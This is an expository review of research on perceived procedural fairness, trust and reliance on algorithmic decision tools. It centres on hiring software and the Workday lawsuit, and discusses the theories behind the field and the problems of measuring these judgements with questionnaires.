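# Procedural Fairness, Trust and the Continued Use of Algorithmic Tools

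## What procedural fairness, trust and continued use mean

Procedural fairness is the fairness of how a decision is made, as distinct from the fairness of the decision itself. Psychologists began studying how people judge it in the 1970s, first in legal disputes and later in workplaces, health services, policing and government. Researchers have since applied the idea to algorithmic decision-making, in which software makes or substantially shapes decisions using fixed rules or patterns learned from data. They are interested in whether people who think an algorithmic system decides by a fair procedure trust it more and therefore keep using it. If so, this matters in practice because an employer with one vacancy and three hundred applicants, for example, has to disappoint nearly all of them but can choose how it decides.

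Hiring illustrates these terms well because software now does much of the early sorting of applicants. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, cite surveys of American human resources staff in which the share of organisations using AI for personnel work rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025.

Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He claims that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He also alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). A federal judge refused to dismiss the claims (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward,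 putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026), but they remain allegations. More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case that concerns age. Workday describes itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge", and argues in its November 2026 court filings that each employer switches on and configures the features (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026).

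Someone in Mobley's position could have several separate complaints. He might think he deserved an interview more than the people who got one, which is a complaint about distributive fairness, the fairness of the outcome. He might think the software compared applicants badly, for instance by marking down a gap in employment caused by illness, which is a complaint about procedural fairness. He might object that nobody told him why he failed, or that the reason he got was a stock phrase. That complaint concerns informational fairness, which is whether the people responsible explained the decision adequately and truthfully. Or he might resent the curt automatic message rejecting him, which concerns interpersonal fairness, whether people are treated politely and respectfully during the process. A decision can be fair in some of these ways and not in others. For example, a courteous, well-explained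 rejection can still rest on an arbitrary ranking.

All of these differ from outcome favourability, which is whether a person got what they wanted. For example, a candidate can win a job that she thinks somebody else deserved.

Colquitt, in *Organizational Justice*, a handbook chapter from 2012, traces how researchers arrived at the four kinds of fairness. In the early years they studied outcomes alone. Adams proposed in 1965 that people compare what they get, relative to what they put in, with the same ratio for someone else, and feel fairly treated when

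my outcome ÷ my input = the other person's outcome ÷ the other person's input.

A rejected applicant seldom learns who got the job, so he can hardly judge the fairness of the outcome by comparing himself with that person. In the 1970s, researchers turned to the fairness of procedures. In 1986 Bies and Moag, who were studying recruitment, added the treatment people receive during a procedure. Greenberg later divided this treatment into the respect people are shown and the information they are given.

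When researchers measure the four kinds of fairness with separate questionnaire items, the scores overlap considerably. Colquitt reports correlations in the .50s between distributive and procedural fairness and in the .60s between procedural and informational fairness. At a correlation of .6, two measures share about 36% of their variance. People can tell the four kinds apart, but those who feel unfairly treated in one way tend to feel unfairly treated in the others, so a study that measures only procedural fairness may partly capture annoyance about the result.

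### Control, rules and standing

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began the study of procedure with disputes before a judge. In their first experiment, the judge could impose a result under both procedures tested (Lind, Tyler and Huo, 1997, *Procedural Context and Culture*). Thibaut, Walker and their students found that people thought a procedure was fairer when it let them argue their case, even when the outcome was bad for them.

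In their 1975 book, Thibaut and Walker explained the finding in terms of control. Process control is influence over what goes into a decision, including which evidence counts and who presents it. Outcome control is power over the result. In work on algorithms, it usually means the power to change a decision or appeal against it afterwards. A litigant in an adversarial court has a lot of process control but leaves the result to the judge. An applicant who uploads a CV to a screening system may have little control of either kind. He writes the CV, but the vendor and the employer decide what the software looks for, and he may have nobody to appeal to.

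In 1978 Thibaut and Walker argued that the right procedure depends on the dispute. When a dispute is about a fact, they said, the aim is truth, and an investigator should control the evidence. When two sides compete for the same thing, the aim is justice, and the parties should control the evidence. They put all legal cases in the second group, but Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, found in three experiments that the public sees a "whodunit" murder case as mainly about truth. People also see a tribunal as more legitimate when its procedure suits the kind of dispute. Screening job applicants involves both kinds of question. Whether a nurse holds a licence is a fact, and few people would want a hearing about it, but choosing which of forty licensed nurses to interview is a contest over something scarce. Sevier studied courts, so extending the result to software is conjecture,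 but it would explain why a person might accept an algorithm for one part of a decision and resent it for another.

LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, including Thibaut and Walker, argue in *Procedure* that nobody can identify an acceptable procedure without considering how the participants perceive it. The whole field works from that premise, although a biased procedure can look fair to the people it harms.

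In *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?*, Leventhal (1980) turned from disputes to allocation, or how groups and organisations distribute rewards, punishments and resources. His six rules for a fair procedure came decades before machine learning was used in hiring, but each can easily be turned into a question about that use.

| Leventhal's rule | Meaning | A question about screening software |
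|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same treatment for different people and at different times | Would an identical application get the same score next week, or under another name? |
| Bias suppression | No prejudice or self-interest in the decision | Does the score depend on race, age or disability, directly or through a stand-in such as year of graduation? |
| Accuracy | Good information and sound use of it | What share of qualified applicants does the software reject? |
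| Correctability | A way to reverse mistakes | Can an applicant get a person to look again, and can that person overrule the score? |
| Representativeness | Regard for the concerns of everyone whom the decision affects | Did anyone ask applicants what the software ought to take into account? |
| Ethicality | Agreement with ordinary moral standards | Does the software use information that applicants never knowingly supplied? |

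Software has an advantage on consistency, the first of these rows, because a fixed program gives identical applications identical scores and a tired recruiter may not. But it can also repeat the same prejudice thousands of times, so a system can do well on consistency and terribly on bias suppression. An applicant outside the system can answer almost none of the questions. Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, therefore built their framework for algorithms around transparency as well as control. They argue that a system should make its standards clear enough for people to judge whether they are appropriate, but add that transparency cannot guarantee a favourable verdict, because people who see the standards may judge them unfair.

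People want more than control over the result, because they rate a procedure as fairer when they can speak even if they speak too late to change anything. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed that people look to a procedure for signs of their standing in the group or society behind it. These signs are benevolence (the authority considers their needs and tries to be fair), status recognition (it treats them with the dignity due to a full member) and neutrality (it decides on an open and accurate assessment of the facts). Lind and colleagues tested the idea on 729 students in California, Germany and Hong Kong, who each recalled a real dispute and answered questions about it, and on American and Japanese students who rated ways of settling an imaginary one. Students who felt they had a voice also tended to think the procedure fair, and the signs of standing appeared to account for the connection.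 This pattern fits the theory, but the students supplied every rating themselves, so it doesn't establish what caused what.

The control account and the standing account lead to different predictions about algorithms. If applicants want an appeal because it corrects mistakes, they should want it most from a system that makes many. Wang and colleagues asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of imaginary hiring systems that wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. Offering an appeal made a system more attractive by about the same amount at the high error rate as at the low one. This is hard to explain if applicants want appeals only to correct errors, although participants were not told how well the appeal worked, and some may have doubted that it would catch the extra mistakes.

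### The fair process effect

The fair process effect is the finding that people accept an unfavourable outcome more readily when the procedure seemed fair. Huo, Smith and colleagues (1996) put it more broadly: earlier research suggests that people accept an authority's decisions more readily when they feel fairly treated, whatever the outcome. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) argue that nobody can study the two influences apart, because the effect of the procedure depends on how favourable the outcome was, and the reverse. A simple equation shows what this means:

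acceptance = a + b × F + c × P − d × (F × P)

F is 1 if a person got what she wanted and 0 if she did not, and P is 1 if the procedure seemed fair to her and 0 if it did not. A procedure that seems fair raises acceptance by c among people who lost (F = 0) and by c − d among people who won (F = 1). Workplace studies usually find that d is above zero, so a procedure that seems fair raises acceptance more among losers and narrows the gap in acceptance between winners and losers.

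The equation also shows how the effect could be illusory. If people called a procedure fair only because they won, winners would report both more fairness and more acceptance. The two would correlate across the whole sample, but c would be about zero when researchers compared people who had received the same outcome.

In a 1989 study that Colquitt describes, Folger and Konovsky surveyed employees of a manufacturing plant about their latest pay rise. Satisfaction with pay depended mostly on the size and fairness of the rise, while trust in the supervisor depended more on how the company had decided on it.

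### Trust, reliance and use

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives the usual definition of trust. Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that this party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control it. The paper names three grounds for trust. Ability is competence at the task. Benevolence is a wish to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles the truster finds acceptable. People also differ in their general readiness to trust, which matters most when they know nothing yet about the other party.

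It is hard to show that fairness produces trust, because the two concepts overlap. Mayer and colleagues include a "strong sense of justice" in integrity, so a person who calls a system fair has already granted part of what makes it trustworthy. Lind and Tyler count trust in an authority's benevolence among the causes of perceived fairness. Some correlation between fairness and trust is therefore built into the concepts, and researchers who find one in a survey have to show that it reflects more than this overlap. Fairness heuristic theory is one attempt to establish which causes the other. It proposes that people use their impression of a fair procedure as a shortcut for deciding whether to trust.

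It is also unclear whom an applicant trusts when he trusts "the system". Mayer and colleagues wrote about trust in a party that people see as acting by its own will. In their example, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. Ability applies easily to software, but benevolence and integrity may belong to the vendor or the employer, and in Mobley's case the parties are in court over which of them decided anything.

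Trust, on this definition, is an attitude, which Mayer and colleagues distinguish from behaviour. A person takes a risk when her trust exceeds the danger she sees in the situation, so two recruiters with equal trust in a ranking tool may act differently if one is hiring a summer intern and the other a surgeon. Reliance is the observable behaviour of following a system's output, as when a recruiter telephones the five applicants at the top of the list. First adoption is the decision to start using a system, which people make before they have any experience of it, based on reputation, price or a manager's orders. Continued use is use after they have seen the system succeed and fail. It can occur without reliance, as when a recruiter opens the ranking every morning for a year but ignores it. Researchers often measure only continuance intention, a person's stated intention to keep using a system,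 which people do not always carry out.

In Mayer and colleagues' model, the results of trusting a party affect later views of its ability, benevolence and integrity. A recruiter who has hired good people with a tool over twelve months will trust it partly for that reason. If she then fills in a questionnaire, she may rate the tool as very fair and report high trust and firm plans to keep using it, and the good hires could explain all three answers.

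### Who is judging, and who can leave

The recruiter is a user because she works with the tool and can follow it, ignore it or stop using it. Mobley is a decision subject, someone an algorithm makes a decision about. A member of the public who reads about his case and gives an opinion in a survey is an observer. One person can hold two of these positions at once. For example, a driver for a platform is a user when he accepts or declines the trips it offers, and a decision subject when its software rates him.

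The distinction affects how much a study can prove. Lee and colleagues, reviewing the field in 2019, complained that most work on the perceived fairness of algorithms used hypothetical settings, with online crowd workers judging imaginary decisions about hiring, insurance or reoffending. Wang and colleagues, writing in 2026, note that the main experiments comparing human and algorithmic decision-makers, as theirs does, still relied on third parties, and that people subject to a decision react differently from observers. Their own respondents were looking for work, which brings them closer to Mobley's position, but no system in the experiment judged them. Observers have nothing at stake and no account to close. Their answers can help researchers understand how a procedure affects fairness judgements, but provide very little evidence about continued use.

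A user with alternatives chooses to keep using a tool, so a long record of use is reasonable evidence that it suits her. A decision subject often has no such choice. About two-thirds of Americans would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions, according to 2023 Pew Research Center figures cited by Wang and colleagues. But such employers are hard to avoid, because Workday alone has more than 11,500 organisations as customers, according to its own court filing, and an applicant usually cannot tell which of them have turned the screening on. Mayer and colleagues observed in 1995 that people without alternatives may cooperate with a party they do not trust at all. Mobley, who is suing Workday, alleges that he submitted more than a hundred applications through its software. In a log that recorded only applications submitted, he would appear to be one of its most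 loyal users.

Continued use by people who cannot leave is better evidence of a lack of alternatives than of fairness, so researchers need other signs. They can look at whether applicants accept or contest a decision, file complaints, reword their CVs to suit the software, or would leave if they could.

With the terms fixed, the claim becomes a chain:

features of the system → perceived procedural fairness → trust → reliance and continued use

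In the proposed sequence, an employer adds an explanation or a route of appeal, which leads applicants or recruiters to judge the procedure fairer. They then trust the system more and keep using it, or cooperate more willingly if they have no choice about using it. Any one of these links could fail while the others hold. A favourable outcome, or trust that people already had, could also lead them both to judge the procedure fairer and to keep using the system, even if the procedure itself had no effect.

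## How perceived procedural fairness is measured

Researchers cannot observe perceived procedural fairness directly, so nearly all of them measure it with a questionnaire. They describe a decision to participants, or put them through one, and then ask for ratings, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. The wording of the questions varies a great deal between studies, and some wordings by themselves make a study likely to find a link between fairness and trust.

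### Asking about fairness and asking about rules

The simplest method is to ask a single question. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies, seven of which used one question such as "how fair did you perceive the decision?" This is quick and lets people apply their own idea of fairness, but it is ambiguous, because "the decision" can mean how an employer chose or whom it chose. A rejected applicant who answers 2 out of 7 may think that the ranking was arbitrary, or only that she should have got the job.

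A single answer is also noisy, since people misread questions and tick the wrong box. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people. Low reliability weakens any correlation that researchers observe:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Single questions can make the link between fairness and trust look weaker than it is. For example, if the true correlation is 0.6, and reliability is 0.5 for a single fairness question and 0.9 for a longer trust scale, the measured correlation will be about 0.40.

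*Grading by AI makes me feel fairer?*, an experiment with college students, distinguishes direct from indirect questions. A direct question is about fairness itself, such as how fair a committee was in making its decision. An indirect question is about something that makes a procedure fair, such as whether the committee treated every applicant equally. Many researchers take their indirect questions from Colquitt's 2001 questionnaire. Seven of its 20 items are about procedures. They cover voice, influence over the outcome, consistency, bias, accuracy, appeals and ethical standards, so they combine Thibaut and Walker's two kinds of control with most of Leventhal's rules.

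Researchers adapt the items by naming the algorithm or the platform. In *Voice in the algorithmic era*, gig workers rated whether they had been able to express their "views and feelings" about a platform's algorithmic procedures. In *Time-Based Stress and Procedural Justice*, a study of pay set by software, workers rated the statement "I had influence over the outcomes of those procedures". Görlitz and colleagues wrote 16 new items on all four kinds of fairness. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, gave these items to participants before and after they worked with the algorithm. Participants could also answer "does not apply", which is valuable because most applicants don't know whether a screening system used accurate information and would otherwise have to guess.

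Some adaptations change the content as well as the names, so two studies can both report "procedural fairness" with hardly a question in common. Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021), in *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making*, ran a pilot in which 58 people read about applicants whom an automated system had refused a home loan. Participants rated five statements about procedural fairness. Three concerned rules: the procedures are free of bias, uphold ethical standards, and rest on "facts, not personal biases and opinions". The other two stated directly that the procedures and the treatment of the applicant were fair. None concerned voice, influence or appeals. If the lender introduced an appeal, it would directly affect answers to Colquitt's seven items, but it would affect answers to these five only if people thought the procedure fairer as a result.

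Questions about rules can be misleading in experiments. If researchers tell half the applicants that they can appeal and then ask all of them whether they could, the first group will score higher because they read the description, even if they think the procedure no fairer. Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, treat perceived fairness as a judgement "downstream from justice", meaning that people notice how a procedure works and then decide whether it is fair. On that view, answers about rules mostly record what people noticed, and asking directly whether the procedure is fair comes closer to measuring their judgement. Researchers who average the two kinds of answer cannot tell whether the appeal changed anyone's opinion.

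### Scales for hiring, and choices between systems

General questions miss some of what matters to job applicants. The psychologist Gilliland proposed ten rules for fair selection, including job relatedness, an opportunity to perform, feedback, honesty, propriety of questions and a chance of reconsideration. Colquitt's seven items include no close equivalent to the opportunity to perform, but that rule fits Mobley's allegation that software turned him away before any employer considered him.

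Other hiring scales are short and direct. *Who should be first?*, which compared interview processes with an AI interviewer in the first or second round, used a four-item scale by Newman and colleagues. One item asks whether it seems fair how the interview process settles who gets a job opportunity. This wording clearly refers to the process, and participants can respond without knowing how the software works.

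Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, used a broader scale. They told workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, that an algorithm had assessed them for a "Master" qualification, which gives access to better-paid work. In fact the researchers assigned passes and fails at random. The workers then rated six statements from 1 to 7:

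- the process is fair;
- it is fair to job-seekers;
- it is fair to the employer;
- the organisation's resulting decisions will be fair;
- the process will lead to great hiring decisions;
- the process will make mistakes.

The researchers adapted the statements from earlier studies, which may be why the statements mention hiring even though the workers were seeking a qualification, not a job. Only the first three statements are about the process. The fourth is about distributive fairness, and the last two are about how well the algorithm works.

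Researchers can also avoid the word "fair" and ask people to choose between systems. Three of the studies in Starke and colleagues' review inferred fairness from such choices, as did the 2026 experiment in which American job seekers chose between pairs of hiring systems. Choosing forces people to weigh one feature against another, whereas on a rating scale they can call every safeguard important. It also keeps people who tend to tick high numbers from appearing more positive than others. However, choices measure how much people want a feature, and fairness is only one reason for wanting it. An applicant may choose a system with an appeal because she thinks it is fairer or because she thinks it gives her a second chance at the job.

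### What Cronbach's alpha can show

Researchers who use several items nearly always report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the answers to the items go together. If there are k items and the mean correlation between pairs of them is r, then, provided the answers to each item vary by about the same amount,

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Alpha rises when the items correlate more strongly, but also when there are more of them. Wang, Harper and Zhu report an alpha of 0.91 for their six items. Solving the equation for r gives

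r = α / (k − (k − 1)·α) = 0.91 / (6 − 5 × 0.91) = 0.91 / 1.45 ≈ 0.63

The same calculation for other scales shows how little alpha reveals on its own.

| Study | Items | Alpha | Implied mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Who should be first?* | 4 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Wang, Harper and Zhu | 6 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| *Time-Based Stress and Procedural Justice* | 7 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| *Voice in the algorithmic era* | 20 | 0.949 | 0.48 |
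| *Michael is better than Mehmet* | 16 | 0.857 | 0.27 |

The four items in *Who should be first?* correlate so strongly that they must be close to paraphrases of one another. The 20 items for gig workers have almost the same alpha, but their mean correlation is much lower. Their alpha is a single figure for all four kinds of fairness, so it doesn't show whether the seven procedural items belong together.

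A high alpha is also compatible with a scale that measures two things. Suppose that Wang, Harper and Zhu's first three statements measured whether people thought the process fair and the last three measured whether they expected good results. Six statements make 15 pairs, six within these groups and nine between them. If the correlation were 0.9 within each group and only 0.45 between them, the mean would be

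(6 × 0.9 + 9 × 0.45) / 15 = 0.63

and alpha would still be 0.91. These correlations are invented, but they show that the published alpha is what one would expect either from a single opinion or from two opinions that share about a quarter of their variance.

The statements plausibly measure two opinions, one about whether the process is fair and one about the quality of its results. A person can think a process fair and still expect it to make mistakes, as most people do with juries. Every participant had also seen a table of the algorithm's error rates, which in one version were between 6% and 7% for every group, so anybody who had read it knew that the algorithm would make mistakes, however fair it seemed. A worker whom the algorithm has just failed may also doubt that it makes great decisions because she thinks it got her own case wrong. Workers who passed rated the algorithm as fairer,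 but this may partly reflect their opinion of its results, since part of the scale concerns the quality of those results.

Some reported alphas are harder to interpret. *Grading by AI makes me feel fairer?* reports an alpha of 0.67 for what it describes as a one-item measure. Alpha requires at least two items, so either students answered the question more than once or the figure is a mistake. *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* combines participants' ratings of how fair one judge's decision-making process was with their responses to three statements about judges in general, such as that they "seldom consider the views of all sides". The alpha of 0.74 is acceptable, but the combined score mixes participants' reactions to one procedure with their existing opinions of judges.

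### The search for a scale made for algorithms

A high alpha is only a small part of validating a scale, which means showing that it measures what it is meant to measure. Starke and colleagues found 16 studies that adapted existing fairness scales, seven that used single questions and three that relied on choices. They found no validated scale covering the different kinds of fairness for algorithmic decisions. Their search ended in March 2021, and the published version of their review, *Fairness perceptions of algorithmic decision-making* (2022), covers 58 studies.

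Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, in *On a Scale of 1 to 5*, re-examined 43 of the studies that Starke and colleagues had identified. Of these, 19 used single items, 15 reused or adapted older items, and only one had even partly validated its measure. The two teams reached the same conclusion about validation, but the single-item share is much higher than in the 2021 count, perhaps because the newer studies differed or because the teams classified studies differently.

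Tolsdorf and colleagues also tested an adapted scale by rewriting Colquitt's fairness questions for AI chatbots and giving them to 122 Americans. They used factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers are correlated. The questions formed one acceptable group, rather than a separate group for each kind of fairness. The researchers concluded that nobody could meaningfully interpret separate scores for each kind, and suspected that the same was true of other studies using adapted versions.

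A larger study points the other way. In *How trust prospectively predicts perceived fairness and learning motivation*, Fu, Ouyang and Wu (2026) surveyed 450 Chinese undergraduates about AI teaching assistants, also using questions adapted from Colquitt. Their data fitted a model that separated distributive, procedural and interactional fairness (interactional fairness covers how people are treated and the explanations they get). The difference may come from the systems. A general chatbot allocates very little, so its users may have nothing to base separate judgements on, while students can compare the help and marks they get with how the assistant arrives at them. The difference could also come from the methods, since Fu and colleagues grouped the questions in advance and tested the fit, whereas Tolsdorf and colleagues also derived groups from the data. Either way, researchers who want a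 separate procedural score have to show in their own data that people make the distinction.

Later work has not yet filled the gap. In *Perceived Fairness and the Machine Learning Development Process*, Mishra and Khazanchi (2025) describe their work as scale development. They held focus groups with nine software developers, reviewed the literature and proposed three attributes of perceived fairness (transparency, accountability and representativeness) with eleven sub-attributes. They define these but provide no questionnaire items, and leave the survey to future work. The list also reflects the developers' position, because they can judge whether each step of a machine-learning process is traceable, which a rejected applicant cannot do.

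In *Development and validation of the Attitudes Toward Algorithms Scale*, Bock and Rosenthal-von der Pütten (2025) validated the scale over three studies. It measures beliefs about the objectivity, ethicality and performance of algorithmic decision-making in general, with items such as "Algorithms do not favor anyone". It therefore cannot show whether people think a particular employer's procedure is fair. It could be very useful for recording what people thought of algorithms before they encountered the one under study. It will still need checking in each new setting, because the seven ethicality items had an alpha of only 0.615 in *Michael is better than Mehmet*.

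Most of this work also comes from a few rich countries. Of the 39 studies that Starke and colleagues reviewed in 2021, 23 took place in the United States. In *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025) instead conducted a bilingual survey of university students in Bangladesh, using five everyday scenarios that included ride-sharing, beauty filters and targeted advertising. Few of these scenarios involve a decision about a person as hiring does, so a student who calls a beauty filter unfair may mean something quite different from a job applicant who objects to a ranking.

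Lindermayr and colleagues suggest that people judge a system based on their own idea of how it works, which may be wrong. They plan to find out what those ideas are before testing their framework with surveys and experiments. For example, an applicant might believe that software rejected her for her accent when it never processed any sound. Her low rating would be sincere, but no change to the actual procedure would raise it until she learned how the system works.

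### Keeping fairness apart from trust

Testing whether fairness produces trust requires scales that can distinguish the two. Discriminant validity is evidence that two scales measure different things. In Schoeffer and colleagues' pilot, procedural fairness correlated more strongly with trustworthiness, its supposed effect (0.78), than with informational fairness, another kind of fairness (0.47). If the procedural fairness and trustworthiness scales each had a reliability of 0.9, the formula given earlier would put the true correlation between them at about 0.87. The sample was tiny, but a correlation that high would mean that few people find a system fair and still distrust it.

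The wording explains part of this. One trust statement was that the system is trustworthy "based on my understanding of the decision-making procedures". Participants had just rated the fairness of those procedures, so they could easily reuse that judgement when rating trust.

An even clearer example is Fu and colleagues' 15-item trust scale, which includes the item "The AI teaching assistant operates according to fair and ethical principles". A student who agrees with this is saying that the assistant is fair, but the answer counts towards trust. If students also rate the fairness of the assistant's procedures, the two scores will correlate partly because the researchers asked about fairness twice. The item follows from Mayer and colleagues' theory, in which integrity is one of the grounds for trust, but it makes the scale poorly suited to testing whether fairness and trust affect each other.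 *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, a 2025 paper on large language models, goes further and counts fairness as one of eight dimensions of trustworthiness, so a correlation between its trustworthiness score and perceived fairness would be close to meaningless.

Fu and colleagues checked that their scales were distinct. One check divides the average correlation between items on different scales by the average correlation between items on the same scale. A result near 1 means that the scales are indistinguishable, and theirs were all below the usual limit of 0.85. But this limit is generous. If items correlate at 0.5 within each scale and at 0.4 across the two, the ratio is 0.8 and the scales pass, although they share about 64% of their variance after correction for noise. The check also cannot show how much of the remaining correlation comes from shared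 wording. Removing the overlapping items and rerunning the analysis would be a simple way to test this. The results do offer some indirect reassurance, because trust in the assistant's ability, which the researchers measured with items about competence, predicted later procedural fairness at least as well as trust in its integrity did.

Common method variance can make scores on two scales correlate even when their wording has nothing in common, because the same person answers both in the same way. Some people tick high numbers whatever the question, some are in a good mood, and some try to make their answers look consistent. If these influences account for 20% of the variance in a fairness score and 20% of the variance in a trust score, they produce a correlation of 0.20 between the two even if the underlying opinions are unrelated.

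Random assignment solves only part of this problem. If researchers randomly choose who gets an explanation, a habit of ticking high numbers cannot explain why that group gives higher fairness ratings. But they cannot randomly assign fairness judgements. When they correlate fairness with trust within the experiment, they are still comparing two sets of answers from the same people, and the habit could raise both.

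Fu and colleagues took more precautions than most. They surveyed students three times at four-week intervals, shuffled the items and varied the labels on the answer scales. They also estimated a separate factor for the shared method, which accounted for 4.8% of the variance in the items, though this figure depends on the statistical model they chose. Waiting four weeks removes the effect of a passing mood but not that of a lasting habit of ticking high numbers. Their main analysis helps correct for that habit by comparing each student with his or her own average. A stronger safeguard is to measure one side of the relationship without a questionnaire, for instance by recording whether students follow the assistant's advice.

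### Comparing human and algorithmic deciders

Fourteen of the studies in Starke and colleagues' review compared how fair people find human and algorithmic decisions. Such comparisons assume that the questions mean the same thing in both cases, a property known as measurement invariance. One can write a person's answer to an item as

answer = τ + λ × F + error

where F is how fair the person thinks the procedure is, λ (the loading) is how strongly the answer depends on that opinion, and τ (the intercept) is the answer's starting level. Researchers test for invariance in three steps:

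1. Configural invariance means that the items form the same groups for both deciders.
2. Metric invariance means that each item also has the same λ for both. Researchers can then compare relationships, such as whether fairness goes with trust more strongly for algorithms than for people.
3. Scalar invariance means that each item also has the same τ for both. Only then can researchers compare average scores and conclude that people find one decider fairer.

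The third step might fail if an item favors one kind of decision-maker for reasons other than fairness. Schoeffer and colleagues' item about facts and "personal biases and opinions" almost describes software, which has no personal opinions. Some of their participants said this, and thought the automated system fair because it judged everyone by the same rules. Others objected that its decisions lacked humanity, which none of the five items covers. If people find a manager and a program equally fair, but give the program an extra point on one item of a two-item scale because it has no personal opinions, its average will be half a point higher although nobody thinks it fairer. If the other item were replaced with one about attention to individual circumstances, on which people may mark software down, the manager could score higher instead.

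Starke and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Kaibel and colleagues in which participants rated algorithms higher on consistency and people higher on personableness. Participants may really see the two deciders this way, but it means that which one scores higher overall depends on how many questions the researchers included about each quality.

Fu and colleagues tested all three levels and found that their questions worked the same way at each of the three surveys. The students rated AI teaching assistants each time, so the result supports comparisons between weeks of a semester, but it provides no evidence that the questions would work the same way for a human teacher. Researchers would need to test that separately, with one group rating the AI and another rating the human, before interpreting a difference in averages. The same problem arises when researchers compare applicants with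 recruiters or survey people in two languages.

### Measuring trust and reliance

Researchers studying public attitudes to AI also often use perception, attitude, acceptance and trust interchangeably, according to Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025). Their review, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, covered 251 works, nearly 60% of which relied on surveys. One way to avoid this confusion is to stay close to the definition of trust as willingness to be vulnerable. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) does this by treating trust as willingness to be subject to a decision-maker. A question about that willingness does not mention fairness, so people can answer it differently from a fairness question. For example, a parent might consider a lottery for school places fair but still not want it to decide which school her child attends.

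Validated trust scales exist, but they do not always perform as well in new settings. Tolsdorf and colleagues considered a 12-item human-computer trust scale the most rigorous available. Its developers had found that the items formed four groups, but among chatbot users they formed three.

Questionnaires about trust cannot replace measures of behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of people who made decisions with advice from AI, all selected because they measured behaviour. Only five used an established questionnaire on trust in automation, and four used ratings of perceived trust, so at most nine could compare what people said about trust with what they did. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, or rely on one they do not trust because they have no choice.

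In 20 of the studies, participants made their own decision first, saw the advice and then decided again. To see why the order matters, suppose a recruiter decides which of 100 applicants to interview, first alone and then with a recommendation for each, and that the right answers later become known.

| Her first decision | The recommendation | Applicants | Final decisions that match the recommendation |
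|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 58 | 58 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | 22 | 16 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 8 |

A user's final decisions match the tool's recommendations in 91 of 100 cases. This agreement fraction makes her look extremely reliant on the tool, but in 66 of those cases she had already reached the same answer before seeing any advice. The switch fraction, which is how often she changed her answer to match the recommendation, is 25% and is a better sign of the tool's influence.

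Neither figure shows whether she was wise to follow the tool. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, which she did in 17 of 20 cases, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, which she did in 6 of 80. Some researchers count only the cases where she and the tool initially disagreed. When the tool was right and she was wrong, she switched in 16 of 22 cases, a relative AI reliance of 73%. When she was right and the tool was wrong, she kept her own decision in only 3 of 12, a relative self-reliance of 25%. Her accuracy still rose from 70% to 77%, so a study that measured only accuracy would miss how often she gave up correct decisions.

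These distinctions affect how to interpret any link between fairness and reliance. If an explanation makes a tool seem fairer and the agreement fraction rises, recruiters may be accepting more good advice, more bad advice, or both. The setting also matters, because the participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies and seven studies simulated the AI. Raees and Papangelis also note that most studies measure reliance one interaction at a time and few track how it changes over time. Such figures are a weak guide to whether a recruiter will still use a tool after a year.

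These measures also don't apply to decision subjects, who get no advice to follow or ignore. Researchers have mostly asked them about their intentions instead. In studies that Starke and colleagues describe, Marcinkowski and colleagues (2020) asked students whether they would protest against algorithmic admissions or leave a university that used them, and Acikgoz and colleagues (2020) measured people's intention to take legal action over hiring. These intentions are closer to a decision subject's real options than a plan to "continue using" a system, but they are still questionnaire answers, and respondents can say they would sue without having to do it.

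### What a good measure would include

A good measure would use separate questions for each step of the chain and collect the answers at different times. The table gives a rough example for job applicants screened by software.

| What to measure | Example | When |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier attitude to algorithms | "Algorithms do not favor anyone" | Before the application |
| Beliefs about the procedure | "What do you think the software looked at?" | After the application, before the result |
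| Rules | "I could correct mistakes in the information it used", with "I can't tell" as an option | Before and after the result |
| Procedural fairness | "How fair was the way the employer chose whom to interview?" | Before and after the result |
| Distributive fairness | "How fair was the result you got?" | After the result |
| Outcome favourability | Whether the applicant got an interview, from the employer's records | At the result |
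| Trust | "I would let this software screen me for a job I badly wanted" | Some weeks later |
| Behaviour | Appeals, complaints and new applications, from records | Over the following year |

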